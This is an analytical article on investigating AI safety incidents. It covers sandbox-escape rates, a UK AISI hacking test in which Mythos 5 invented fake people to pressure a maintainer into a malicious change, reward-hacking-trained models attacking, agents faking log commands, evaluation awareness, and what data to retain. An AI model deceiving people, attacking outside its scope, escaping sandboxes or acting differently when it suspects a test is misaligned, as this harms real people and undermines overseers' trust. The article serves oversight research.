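In Anthropic's own chart, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try. Whatever leads models to do this is therefore not unique to Mythos 5. The rates poorly predict behavior in ordinary use because the simulations pressured the models to misbehave.

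Anthropic did not find a single root cause in training. It did find that a copy of Mythos 5 trained on more tasks about respecting limits was less inclined to argue its way around evidence and rules, which is one form of dishonest reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and about 5.2 for a checkpoint saved midway through training. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the finished model's training, partly for fear of making it lazy, and now considers this a mistake.

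It also simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack (get high scores in unintended ways) attacked in 38 per cent of runs. This shows that such training can lead to this kind of attack, though OpenAI's model may have acquired the behaviour differently.

### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

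UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs of the hacking challenge. In 10 of them, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One of the 10 was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The other nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

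In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The transcript is enough to support that judgement because it shows the model deceiving the maintainer. It is harder to tell whether the model also misrepresented its own beliefs in its reasoning.

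The difference between 9 in 43 and 1 in 35 suggests that Mythos 5 was more prone to such behaviour, but the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. This does not explain every case, because UK AISI found in the logs that the same behaviour occurred in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

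The institute then investigated why the model made the malicious change. The model had been using a summary of earlier work to continue a long task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited that summary just before the model made the change, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

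With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still carried on attacking in every observed run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Missing information about the maintainer therefore cannot be the only reason the model attacked.

These experiments examined the model's behaviour, answers and written reasoning, but not its activations. They do not show whether the model considered if the maintainer was real while it was attacking, or only when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of the training to test this. Activations recorded during the attack might help if the researchers could compare them with activations from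 runs in which the maintainer really was simulated.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, showed a similar gap: they often attacked in conditions where they answered that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Similar behaviour is therefore common, but as with Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, it need not have the same cause.

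### Better training or awareness of being tested

Of the seven models, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

The two groups' own statements differ less than this suggests. Opus 5.5 more often considered that its alignment might be under evaluation, and Järviniemi and colleagues write that this awareness may partly explain its improvement. In September, Anthropic wrote that additional alignment training may account for some of the improvement in its most recent models, then Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both explanations could be partly right, and the same training could make a model both more careful and better at recognising tests.

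The content of the model's suspicion also matters. In Anthropic's simulations, newer models took severely harmful actions only when they said the environment was simulated, apparently because they thought nobody would get hurt. In AISI's simulations, models that suspected that their alignment was being tested generally did not attack. If investigators count both suspicions as evaluation awareness, the two effects could cancel out and make awareness look unimportant.

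Researchers could separate the explanations by suppressing the internal signs of recognising an alignment test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, in both an older and a newer model. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the older model normally attacks in 80 per cent of runs and the newer one in 5 per cent, and that suppression raises these rates to 85 and 55 per cent. The share of the improvement that remains is

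(85 − 55) / (80 − 5) = 40 per cent

so recognising the test would account for the other 60 per cent. If the rates hardly changed, better training would be the more likely explanation. Besides the usual controls, the researchers would have to check that they had not changed the model's belief that the environment was simulated. They could then repeat the test on two copies of one model, trained with and without the extra alignment tasks, to see what the training itself had changed.

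### What to keep before an incident

Investigators can run such experiments only if somebody has kept the necessary materials, most importantly the exact weights of every model that ran and copies saved during its training. Anthropic could measure the effect of its alignment tasks because it still had a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training.

Logs need to contain everything the model read and wrote, including its unedited reasoning, its instructions and any summaries of earlier work. The agents must not be able to alter the logs, or investigators may read faked commands, as METR did. Developers also need to check that logging is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the blocking of dangerous exchanges and the logging of flagged ones. Afterwards, the only way to find those exchanges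 was to go back to the raw transcripts.

To rerun the model, investigators also need the software, tools and network settings of the original test, or a good simulation of them, and enough computing power for many attempts. If a model does something in 5.5 per cent of replays, they need 53 independent replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Storing activations is a lower priority, because anyone with the exact weights and text can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. Activations also take up far more space than text. In the earlier example of a model with 2 megabytes of activations per token, a run of 5 million tokens would produce 10 terabytes of activations and about 20 megabytes of text. Storing activations makes sense when a developer plans to delete the weights or will not let outside investigators use them. A single layer would take up 100 gigabytes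 and may be enough for a probe or NLA designed to read that layer.

How long to keep all this depends on how late incidents are discovered. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and might never have found it if it had deleted its transcripts after six months.
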